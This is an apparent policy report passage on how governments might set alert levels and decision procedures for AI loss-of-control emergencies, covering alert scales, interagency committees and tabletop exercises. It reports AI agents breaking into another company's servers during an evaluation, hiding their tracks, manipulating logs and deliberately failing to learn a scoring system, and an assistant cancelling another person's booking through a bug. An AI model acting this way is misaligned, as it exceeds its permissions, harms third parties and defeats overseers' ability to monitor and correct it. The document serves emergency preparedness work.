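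Other governments try to work out what an alert means, and Washington sometimes raises readiness mainly to send them a signal. According to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), the United States used alerts almost routinely in the 1950s and early 1960s to deter adversaries or support diplomacy. Allies noticed too, and in 1959 Canadian officials worried that SAC's nuclear-armed flights over their country might start a war.

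Signals of this kind are easy to miss. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of nuclear forces, hoping to worry Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War, but Moscow did not help. Under a plan published by the National Security Archive, commands were to suspend normal activities without changing the DEFCON level, and to continue until US intelligence showed that the Soviets had noticed. Two weeks after the operation began, the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) found that only a few communist military moves were unusual enough to be possible responses. Military exercises, and crises in Lebanon and Somalia, made even those hard to interpret.

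Nixon wanted the Soviets to notice an alert that Washington had not explained. In an AI emergency, the greater danger would be that a rival misread an alert, much as some Soviet officials may have misread a NATO exercise in 1983. Rice's conversation with Putin is a better precedent than Nixon's alert. The 1959 agreement with Canada is also worth copying, because it required the two governments to agree on what to say publicly when they decided to raise the alert level.

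### DEFCON in an AI emergency

A DEFCON order binds only those under military command. Rumsfeld's order, for example, could not bring down an airliner. If the President or the Defense Secretary raised the DEFCON level because the night staff's agents were still active inside another firm's servers, units might recall their people and prepare aircraft. But the agents would keep running, because the order could not make the developer stop a test or a cloud company disconnect a customer.

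A higher level would be more useful if a foreign state seemed to be using AI to disable American defences, or if officials feared that a rival might exploit a widespread failure. They could limit the alert to one command, for example by moving Cyber Command to DEFCON 3 while keeping the nuclear forces at their existing level. This would put the relevant specialists on duty and probably cause less alarm abroad than a wider alert. If the incident turned out to be a company's accident, officials could lower the level, but they could not be sure that other countries had seen the incident the same way.

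The US government has separate scales for three related problems:

- Networks: the information operations condition (INFOCON), and CYBERCON, its planned replacement, set how tightly the armed forces defend their own computer networks.
- Bases: force protection conditions (FPCON) run from Normal through Alpha to Delta and govern guards, gate checks and other defences against terrorism.
- Continuity of government: COGCON runs from 4, the normal state, to 1, and sets how ready federal agencies must be to move leaders and essential staff to other sites.

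The network scale is the closest to what an AI intrusion would require. If an AI agent got into a military network, commanders could tighten the network's defences without changing the DEFCON level. None of these scales would oblige a power company to do anything about an agent in its own network.

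## Setting alert levels for AI

None of the US military's readiness scales defines how serious an AI incident must be before the government treats it as an emergency. In July 2025, a study by the research organisation RAND found "no clear thresholds" for when an AI loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). Developers' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and there was no consensus on the best warning signs.

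No government appears to have set a threshold since then. China has come closest. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that sorts emergencies at generative AI services into four levels of severity. But the guide is not binding, and it is addressed to companies that provide AI services, so it may not cover agents that escape while a company is testing an unreleased model. Chinese rules in this area also mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures.

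In the United States, the October 2026 practices leave each developer to score its own incidents. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. California and New York have set deadlines for reporting an incident but have not specified when the state must respond to one as an emergency.

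Two proposals from November 2026, neither of them law, would create powers to stop a dangerous model. California's would apply in an "emergency", and the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress have outlined, would apply to a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that both standards depend on judgement rather than measurement.

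### Four candidate scales

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a colour-coded scale to go with its seven indicators of loss of control. The alert level depends on how widespread and how serious the indicators are.

- Level 0 (white): nobody has observed any sign, even in research.
- Level 1 (green): signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2 (yellow): several studies find the same sign, or isolated incidents occur in production, meaning ordinary use.
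- Level 3 (orange): production incidents show a consistent pattern, two or more signs occur together, or signs that used to be sporadic become more frequent or sophisticated.
- Level 4 (red): the criteria include widespread production incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- Level 5 (black): controls have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale.

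The scale also marks a point above which operators cannot return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. In the Institute's Q&A, Ritika Verma, one of the scale's designers, places that point between Levels 3 and 4. She describes Level 4 more cautiously, though, as the stage at which the ability to change course "may start to break down".

The six names and colours match those of the US cyber incident severity schema, which the White House published in 2016. Federal agencies use it to grade incidents by their likely effect on matters such as public safety, national security and the economy. A Level 1 incident is unlikely to affect these, while a Level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable effect. A Level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives. Under the presidential directive issued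 with the schema, an incident at Level 3 or above counts as significant, and agencies can form a joint group to coordinate the response.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe kind of outcome, such as human extinction.

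The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. A 2011 US risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event at $1 billion, and the line is that figure adjusted for inflation. To develop their grades, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The lowest estimate was $30 billion, so none of the 12 was a deviation. They used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so in practice the two are a single measure. They do not intend the boundaries to be exact.

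China's general emergency law has four colours of warning, from blue up to red. Local governments at county level and above issue them. The law also divides the handling of an emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and the TC260 guide applies these four phases to AI.

| Scale | What it measures | Levels | Who declares | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Spread and seriousness of the signs of loss of control | 6 (0 to 5) | Nobody named | No fixed actions |
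| Stix and colleagues | Harm from an event and the difficulty of interrupting it | 3 | Nobody; the grades are for analysis | Nothing automatic; the grades help set priorities |
| US cyber severity schema | Likely effect of one cyber incident | 6 (0 to 5) | Federal cyber agencies | From Level 3, agencies can form a joint coordinating group |
| China's guide for generative AI | Severity of a security incident at an AI service | 4 | Local governments issue warnings under the general law; the guide is addressed to companies | Companies respond in the law's four phases |

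Only the American cyber schema connects a particular level to a decision by the national government. Adapting it would also fit the US AI Action Plan, which calls for building AI into existing incident-response doctrine, as Raunak and Cihon note in *AI Incident Management* (2026), slides for NIST's May workshop. But the schema grades an incident by its likely effects, so an agent that nobody could stop might score low until someone could show what harm it was likely to do. A version for AI would have to record whether the operator still had control, as well as the expected damage.

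### The incidents of 2026 on the Institute's scale

The Institute for Security and Technology published its scale in February 2026 and took no position on the current level. However, the institute reported that the signs had appeared in deployed products as well as in experiments, which meant the level was already at least 2.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to assign to a single level. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into the servers of a real company with real users, which suggests at least Level 2. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Anthropic and Meta then found previously unknown breaches of their own. A pattern across several developers points to Level 3.

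The attack does not meet Verma's test for Level 4, because OpenAI stopped the agents, but there is still a case for that level. *‘We need to slow down’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the agents covered their tracks, manipulated logs and recruited other agents to fail on purpose so that they could learn how the scoring worked. That sounds like strategic concealment, and an analyst could easily count three of the seven signs.

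Level 3 is probably the most reasonable reading, but officials who had to defend it during an emergency would find two gaps in the wording. The Institute does not explain how to treat a test that reaches systems outside the laboratory. It also lists several criteria for Level 4, joined by semicolons and "and/or", without making clear whether meeting one is enough. If it is, a laboratory experiment in which a model hid its reasoning could count as both Level 1 and Level 4.

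The distinction between research and production can also rank a less serious incident above a more serious one. The Indian Express describes an Australian who asked his or her AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant exploited a software bug and reportedly cancelled another member's reservation. This would be a Level 2 incident because it happened in ordinary use, while the Hugging Face attack could remain at Level 1 because it began in a test. Classifying incidents by where their effects occurred would avoid this problem.

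Both events would probably be deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, since neither is likely to have cost anything near $1.4 billion. That grade describes the damage reasonably well, but a duty officer would learn little from it because it covers both a lost gym place and an attack by hundreds of agents.

### How much evidence an action needs

The evidence officials need depends on what they intend to do. Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the loss averted by acting on a real threat, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. The expected gain from acting is p × M, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Acting is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which is when:

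p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pausing one AI system needlessly costs $1 million, and that pausing one that has really escaped its developer's control saves $200 million. The threshold for pausing is then a 1/201, or about 0.5%, probability that the system has escaped. If closing a whole network needlessly costs $100 million, and closing it in a real emergency saves $400 million, the threshold is a 100/500, or 20%, probability that the emergency is real.

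In the earlier invented example, a single alarm meant an 8% chance that an agent had escaped, which is enough to justify pausing the system but not closing the network. A second, independent alarm raised the chance to 89%, which would justify both. Two alarms from teams that had read the same logs meant only a 10% chance, so the network should stay open.

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait. On these numbers, closing the network after the first alarm would lose about 59 on average. Closing it only if the second detector also raised an alarm would gain about 29 on average if the delay did no harm, and about 14 if the delay halved the benefit of closing. The best response to the first alarm is therefore to pause the one system at once and look quickly for independent evidence before doing anything to the network.

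Other omissions are harder to repair. Nobody knows F or M for a real AI emergency, and p may be little better than a guess. If officials set M at the value of every human life, almost any probability will exceed the threshold. The rule also adds up everyone's losses without considering who bears them, although a software company can absorb a day's shutdown more easily than a hospital can. It also doesn't establish whether anyone has the legal power to act.

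The measure might also fail. If a pause succeeded only half the time, M would fall to 100 and the threshold would rise to about 1%. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, ExecutiveGov reports. As an alternative, the workshop discussed containing an agent by restricting its permissions, for example by revoking its credentials.

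Better monitoring would limit the damage from a mistake. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". If they knew which systems an AI agent had reached, they could suspend fewer systems.

Chinese regulators' handling of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 roughly fits the rule. The national computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, according to Zhang and colleagues. This was a fairly light measure against a limited danger, and officials could lift it.

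### What a usable scale needs

The triggers should be observable. Bureau of AI suggests watching for a model that acts outside its test environment, produces deceptive outputs or shows unexpected autonomy in research work. Acting outside the test environment is the best trigger of the three, because network logs can show it and two analysts would probably agree that it had happened. The failure of a monitoring system is another useful trigger. The Vanguard USA reports that the October 2026 practices already advise developers to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering.

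Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has occurred. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a company's internal warning should not be enough for a state governor to claim emergency powers, and suggested requiring a finding by a technical body independent of the company. This is sensible for emergency powers but too slow for a first alert, since even OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A credible company warning should be enough to recall specialists, but officials should need an independent finding to keep the alert level high for long.

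One named official should declare the alert level, with a named deputy who can do so at night. Britain's terrorism threat level is a useful model. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets it independently of ministers, which makes it harder for them to raise or lower it for political reasons. A committee of agencies could advise the official on AI, but if all its members had to agree, one unconvinced member could delay an alert.

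Each level also needs a list of actions that planners have agreed and tested. The illustrative scale below uses the case of the night staff whose agents are inside another firm's servers. None of its levels authorises action against anyone else's computers.

| Level | Trigger | Actions | Lower it when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | An agent breaks its operator's limits but stays on the operator's machines | Duty officers check contacts and request logs | The operator has stopped the agent and explained how it broke the limits |
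| Raised | An agent is active on an outsider's system, or has tampered with its monitors | Agencies recall specialists, warn likely victims and ask cloud companies to keep records | The operator's and victim's logs agree that the activity has ended |
| High | An agent keeps running after its operator has tried to stop it, or has copied itself to machines the operator cannot reach | Senior officials meet; technical teams prepare options for containment | Investigators have removed the known copies, and a search of agreed length has found no more |

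The night staff's report would start at the "raised" alert level. If the staff could not stop their AI agents, the level would move to "high" without anyone having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

The conditions for lowering the alert level could draw on those that the October practices set for restarting agents, such as replaying the incident against the new controls. The agencies also tell developers to investigate similar agents for the same failure, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes. Without that check, an official could lower the level after one agent had stopped while others with the same fault kept running. Nobody can prove that an agent left no copies anywhere, so the official would have to rely on a thorough search of the places it was known to have reached and accept some remaining risk.

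### False alarms, stuck levels and late thresholds

Stix and colleagues worry that, without a clear definition of loss of control, people will raise false alarms over lesser events and others will come to dismiss the danger as speculative. Existing definitions differ enough to make this likely. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably includes a model that cheats on a test. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control", which a cheating model would not meet.

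Even a well-designed scale will produce many false alarms. In the invented example, 11 out of 12 alarms were false, and pausing the system each time was still the right decision. Officials can include lost credibility in F, the total harm from a false alarm. The example assumed that F was 1, but with an 8% chance of a real escape, pausing remains worthwhile as long as F is below about 17. Officials can limit this harm by not announcing the lowest levels publicly and by explaining false alarms afterwards. An adversary might also set off alarms deliberately, which is a good reason to attach only actions that do little harm and can be reversed to the first level.

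An alert can also remain in force long after the reason for it has passed. The United States introduced a five-colour terrorism scale in 2002 and never lowered it below yellow, the middle level. In 2011 the government replaced it with alerts that carry an end date. The scale from the Institute for Security and Technology could also get stuck, because most of its levels depend on what people have observed, and old observations never stop counting. Researchers have already seen all seven signs, so the world can never return to Level 0. Counting only recent observations, such as those from the past six months, would allow the level to fall.

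The Cato Institute commentary recommends that a governor's emergency declaration over AI expire after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it, and that each renewal require fresh evidence. It cites Pennsylvania, whose voters capped declarations at 21 days in 2021 after the state's experience of the pandemic. It argues that these limits would not prevent a governor from acting in the first hours, in response to the objection that emergencies require speed. An alert level gives officials fewer powers than a declaration, so a legislative vote seems unnecessary, but the alert could also expire automatically. The requirement for fresh evidence would need an exception, though. If investigators were still looking for copies of an AI agent, that should be enough to renew the alert.

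Setting the threshold too high would defeat its purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology concedes that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. This is a reason to attach the first real actions to Level 2 or 3, while operators can still intervene.

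Thresholds can also drift upwards as people get used to each new danger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, feared that abandoning fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without ever prompting a response.

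A fixed threshold can also be wrong, particularly if officials wrote it for an earlier generation of models. Companies that follow the EU code define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will pass it, which partly addresses this problem. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed "yellow lines", warning thresholds that a model would cross before reaching an unacceptable "red line". Governments could use both ideas and review their triggers on a fixed date. They should also let the responsible official raise the level for an incident that matches none of the triggers. The official should have to record the reasons, and the higher level should expire within a few days unless someone renews it.

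## Who meets to decide, and what exercises have found

When an AI incident needs a response from several agencies, their officials have to agree on what to do or refer the disagreement to a higher level. The United States has a well-used procedure for this in cyber emergencies but has not published one for AI.

### From the watch floor to the President

The night staff's report that AI agents were inside another firm's servers would probably go first to an operations centre, which an agency staffs around the clock. CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the Pentagon each have one. Duty officers can exchange information, warn possible victims and wake their superiors. A developer in a hurry would probably call whichever agency it already knew, so the officers would have to share the report with one another before anyone had all the available information.

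Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, divides the work after a serious cyber incident. The FBI investigates and tries to disrupt the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, now through CISA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles the intelligence. The directive also provides for a Cyber Response Group, run from the National Security Council, which coordinates policy across agencies, and a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which agencies form to manage a particular incident together.

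The first Trump administration formed a coordination group in December 2020, after hackers entered federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The Biden administration formed another in March 2021 over flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, and invited private companies to take part. Including companies is a useful precedent, because officials could hardly manage an AI incident without the developer's engineers. But Microsoft had only made the vulnerable software. In an AI incident, the intruders might be the developer's own agents, so officials might also need to discuss the company without its engineers present.

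President Trump is not known to have revoked the directive, but the offices it depends on have changed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to shrink her office and merge its cyber intelligence centre into other parts of the office. The directive also covers only cyber incidents, so it might not apply to an AI agent that moved money or machinery without breaching a network.

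If the agencies cannot settle a matter, it goes to the Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the main departments narrow the options. The Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members and chaired by the national security adviser, then prepares a recommendation for the President. In a fast emergency, the deputies might hold only one telephone call. Neither committee has legal powers of its own, so members can order only what their own departments may lawfully do.

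These meetings depend on staff who can write a clear paper overnight, and there are now fewer such staff. The White House sharply cut the National Security Council's staff in May 2025. By then, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was also acting national security adviser, holding both posts as Henry Kissinger did in 1973. The Pentagon should be better prepared, because Congress required the Defense Secretary, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026, with the Deputy Secretary and the armed services' second-ranking officers as members.

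Britain brings ministers, officials and specialists together in COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Prime Minister or another senior minister chairs the meeting, and one department normally leads. Ministers decide collectively and then use their own departments' powers, rather than making a recommendation for a President to decide on. The National Cyber Security Centre's most severe incident category, a national cyber emergency, calls for leadership through COBR.

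### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

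Under its charter, the Force is to review AI risks and the government's existing channels for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. It must also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The Force has 120 days to report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, puts the deadline at 12 February 2027, counting from the Force's first formal meeting on 15 October, when it adopted the charter. Counting from the announcement would make the report due on 1 February.

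At that meeting the leaders divided up the work, with Michael taking reporting and response, Kupor taking critical infrastructure, and Ferguson taking law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's part matters most in an emergency because he is to design the system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The President's science advisers will write a separate study covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

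The Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer, but the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after its first meeting are voluntary. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Clayton said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. A general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress, which goes beyond a review of existing powers.

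By early December, the Force had apparently not published its report or Michael's reporting system. On 3 December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still described the Force's recommendations as work to be done.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had already urged Clayton on 17 November to produce a more definite plan, one that assigns responsibilities to agencies, sets measurable milestones and specifies the resources and legal authorities needed. Their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), also proposes a national contest to shorten the time between discovering a software flaw and protecting people from it. The senators are mostly concerned with strengthening defences before an attack, and they do not ask who would call officials together during one. They do report that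 some banks have found AI agents in customers' accounts and cannot tell whether the customers sent them. That uncertainty would complicate any such meeting.

The Justice Department's task force, set up by a memorandum of 13 October, is the Force's main contact for prosecutions. It keeps investigations from conflicting, recommends enforcement priorities and is to write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI. It has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. According to the law-firm summary in the National Law Review, prosecutors do not appear to need its approval, but the notification process could still slow investigations. In an emergency, the FBI would be collecting evidence from a developer while officials relied on the same developer for help, and the company's lawyers would be aware of both.

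Nobody has publicly given the Force a role in running an emergency, although Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* reports that Clayton's remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". The Force's four leaders do not include the heads of CISA or NIST. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) had recommended a standing group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office, with contingency plans written in advance. A standing group would suit emergencies better than a body set up for 120 days. If the Force's mandate lapses in February, someone else will have to maintain whatever reporting system Michael has built.

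### When the intelligence chief also coordinates policy

Clayton oversees the agencies that would assess an AI threat and coordinates the policy for dealing with it. This helps in a fast incident because he can order an assessment, speak to the developer and reach the President without waiting for another office.

It also makes his assessments harder to trust. Clayton has said of the AI race that "the risk of not being first is high". That view, which many officials share, gives him a reason to hope that an incident at an American company is minor. He has also publicly warned developers about late reporting, which gives him a reason to treat an incident as serious. He may well resist both pressures, but another cabinet member reading the assessment could not be sure that he had. Analysts who knew what policy their chief preferred might also soften a judgement without being asked to.

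Some precedents for combining the two jobs are discouraging. The CIA has long assessed foreign governments and also run covert operations against them. In 1961 its operations staff planned the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs largely without consulting the agency's analysts, and the invasion failed within three days.

Hart and Goldwater's advice to keep warning separate from response would apply here too, and the White House could follow it while Clayton kept both jobs. A career analyst could present the assessment and any dissent to the Principals Committee, and the national security adviser could present the options. NIST's testing centre could give its technical view directly to the committee instead of through the intelligence chief.

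### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The best public evidence of how such a meeting might go comes from an exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In each two-hour run, the players acted as members of the Principals Committee and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The players heard a briefing, questioned an expert, discussed options and agreed on advice for the President, then repeated these steps with worse news.

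In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and are taking over factories, and they do not communicate or reveal their goals.

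In all four runs, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part | Likely result if the suspicion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan | Enemy | A confrontation with a country whose help was needed |
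| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member | Time lost looking for human culprits |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly with other governments | Close partner | Defensive plans shared with the attacker |

The last column is an inference, since the exercise did not test what would follow from a wrong guess. The players saw that they could not combine the first response with the third, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Chinese engineers to help it shut down infected networks. Several players therefore wanted the government to spend more on tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a back channel to Beijing already in place.

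Waiting for a firm attribution was also uncomfortable, because the players worried that more attacks were coming. The less they knew about possible further attacks, the more they favoured aggressive or preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This is dangerous because officials would feel the strongest pressure to act in the first days, when their evidence about the attacker was weakest. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents, roughly the time that passes between the exercise's two turns.

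The players dealt with this partly by looking for "no-regret" steps, which they would take whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, including command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that might be compromised;
- preparing plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

A "no-regret" step here is one that makes sense under every explanation of the attack, though it could still do harm. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that stores its records there, and a sudden effort to protect military command systems might look to Beijing like preparation for war. Planning is the only one of the three steps that officials could begin with almost no risk of harm.

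Much of the discussion concerned things the players did not know how to do. In every run, they asked whether the government could shut down particular kinds of machine and doubted that it could. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also could not say how a shutdown would affect the economy. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to coordinate a response.

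In two runs, the players also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be infected. Others thought this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The players did not reach agreement in either run. Officials could decide what to say in advance, since the arguments on both sides do not depend on who launched the attack.

### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

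Officials in Europe had different difficulties when they played a less extreme scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes one exercise in each of three countries. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

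In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and publishes its weights so that anyone can run it. Any influence the government had over the first developer is now of little use.

The European players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary, if severe, crime problem, and they asked for thresholds agreed beforehand. That question was not a main issue in the American exercise, probably because 26 deaths had settled it. The Europeans had less reason to argue over who was responsible, because they knew from the start that criminals were using FlowGPT. In a real incident, officials could easily have to work out both whether they faced a national crisis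 and who was responsible.

They also depended on the developer's account of what its model could do, because their governments could not reliably check it. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, and so did the government, which would be admitting a failure if it acted against a firm it had promoted. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. In Washington, Kupor has said that the Force will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he raised the possibility of using outside auditors while also having officials able to check compliance themselves. Auditors would help before an incident, but during one the government would still need its own engineers with access to the model.

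The players also thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. They found international negotiations too slow to begin during the crisis.

### How much the exercises can show

These exercises were small. By RAND's count, 50 people took part in the four American runs. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest, about two-thirds, were analysts. One run had nine junior analysts and only one participant with government experience. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger RAND exercise on an AI-generated virus, with ten runs and 119 participants.

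RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and others whom its experts or earlier invitees recommended, so the players may have taken the threat more seriously than a typical cabinet would. RAND also adjusted the scenario between the four runs, which makes it harder to treat them as repetitions of the same test. Philanthropies concerned about AI risk, including Open Philanthropy, provided part of the funding, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

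The scenario assumes the most disputed point, that uncontrolled agents are responsible for the attack. RAND's team deliberately emphasised loss of control, and the players learn this for certain in the second turn. Real officials would probably hear only that it was "likely", with low confidence and one agency dissenting. The intrusions of 2026 were also much milder than the attack in the game, with no reported deaths. So the exercise provides no evidence about how probable such an attack is, and only weak evidence about what a real Principals Committee would recommend.

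Exercises can show where preparation is missing. If people who have held senior posts do not know whether the government can shut down a fleet of delivery robots, that gap is real even if the scenario is far-fetched. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that leaders have often foreseen the forces behind a crisis without planning for the form it took, as before the attacks of September 2001. Exercises are a cheap way to do some of that planning. But the fact that players wanted a capability does not prove that it would work. RAND plans to test some of these capabilities by giving future players faster attribution or written plans, which should show whether their decisions improve.

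### A decision brief

Both sets of exercises suggest that a standard one-page brief would help officials avoid spending the first hour working out what they have been asked to decide. The invented example below shows what the Principals Committee, or a smaller group of officials, might receive two hours after the night staff's call.

| Part of the brief | Entry at 3 a.m. |
| --- | --- |
| What is known | The developer's agents entered another firm's servers at about 1 a.m. Both companies' logs show it. The agents are still active, and nobody has yet searched for copies elsewhere. |
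| Rival explanations | The agents acted without instruction; an outsider stole the developer's passwords; or the agents followed a command hidden in a web page. Login records expected at 5 a.m. should help to test the second. |
| Reversible options | The developer halts these agents and similar ones. The victim disconnects the affected servers, which interrupts service to its customers. A cloud company freezes the accounts that the agents used. |
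| Deadline | 4 a.m., when the victim's automatic backup could copy the agents' files into clean storage. |
| Who must concur | The developer, the victim and the cloud company, each for its own systems. An official with legal power over those systems, or a named deputy, if one of them refuses. |

In this example, the deadline falls an hour before the evidence that would help explain the intrusion arrives. Officials therefore have to choose measures that make sense under all three explanations, such as halting the agents and disconnecting the servers. If the victim can postpone its backup, the deadline moves and officials can wait for the login records, but they wouldn't know they had that choice if their brief said only "urgent".

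The brief should list the later choices that each option would rule out. In the RAND scenario, an early call to Beijing would have left both cooperation and confrontation possible, while moving warships towards Taiwan would have made cooperation very difficult. The brief should also include a default that applies if nobody decides in time. For the night staff's incident, the default might be that the developer's agents stay halted and the victim's servers stay disconnected until someone with authority over them decides otherwise.

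The last line should be short, because listing everyone with an interest would give each of them an informal veto and add to the time spent finding telephone numbers. People can be told afterwards if the law does not require their consent and the measure would not affect their systems.

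## Who may authorise which emergency measure

Officials who have agreed on a response to an AI threat still need someone with the legal power to order it. American law is clearest about the mildest and the most violent measures. Any official may ask a company to stop, and the President may order the armed forces to repel an attack. The law is weakest on the measure officials would probably want first, forcing an unwilling American company to halt an AI system on its own machines.

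The speeds below are rough estimates of the time needed to issue a lawful order. Carrying it out could take longer.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who signs | Main limit | Likely speed | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask a developer to stop | None needed | Any senior official | The company may refuse | Minutes | By agreement |
| Order it to stop | No general statute; perhaps export controls or a court order | Commerce Department; a federal judge | There must be an export, or a breach of some law | Hours to days | Commerce revokes its letter; the court order expires or a judge lifts it |
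| Cut off cloud computing | The provider's contract; emergency economic powers | The provider; the President, then Treasury or Commerce | Emergency powers need a foreign threat | Minutes if the provider is willing, otherwise days | The provider or the government restores service |
| Direct federal agencies' networks | Federal information security law | CISA, for the Homeland Security Secretary | Civilian agencies only | Hours | CISA closes the directive |
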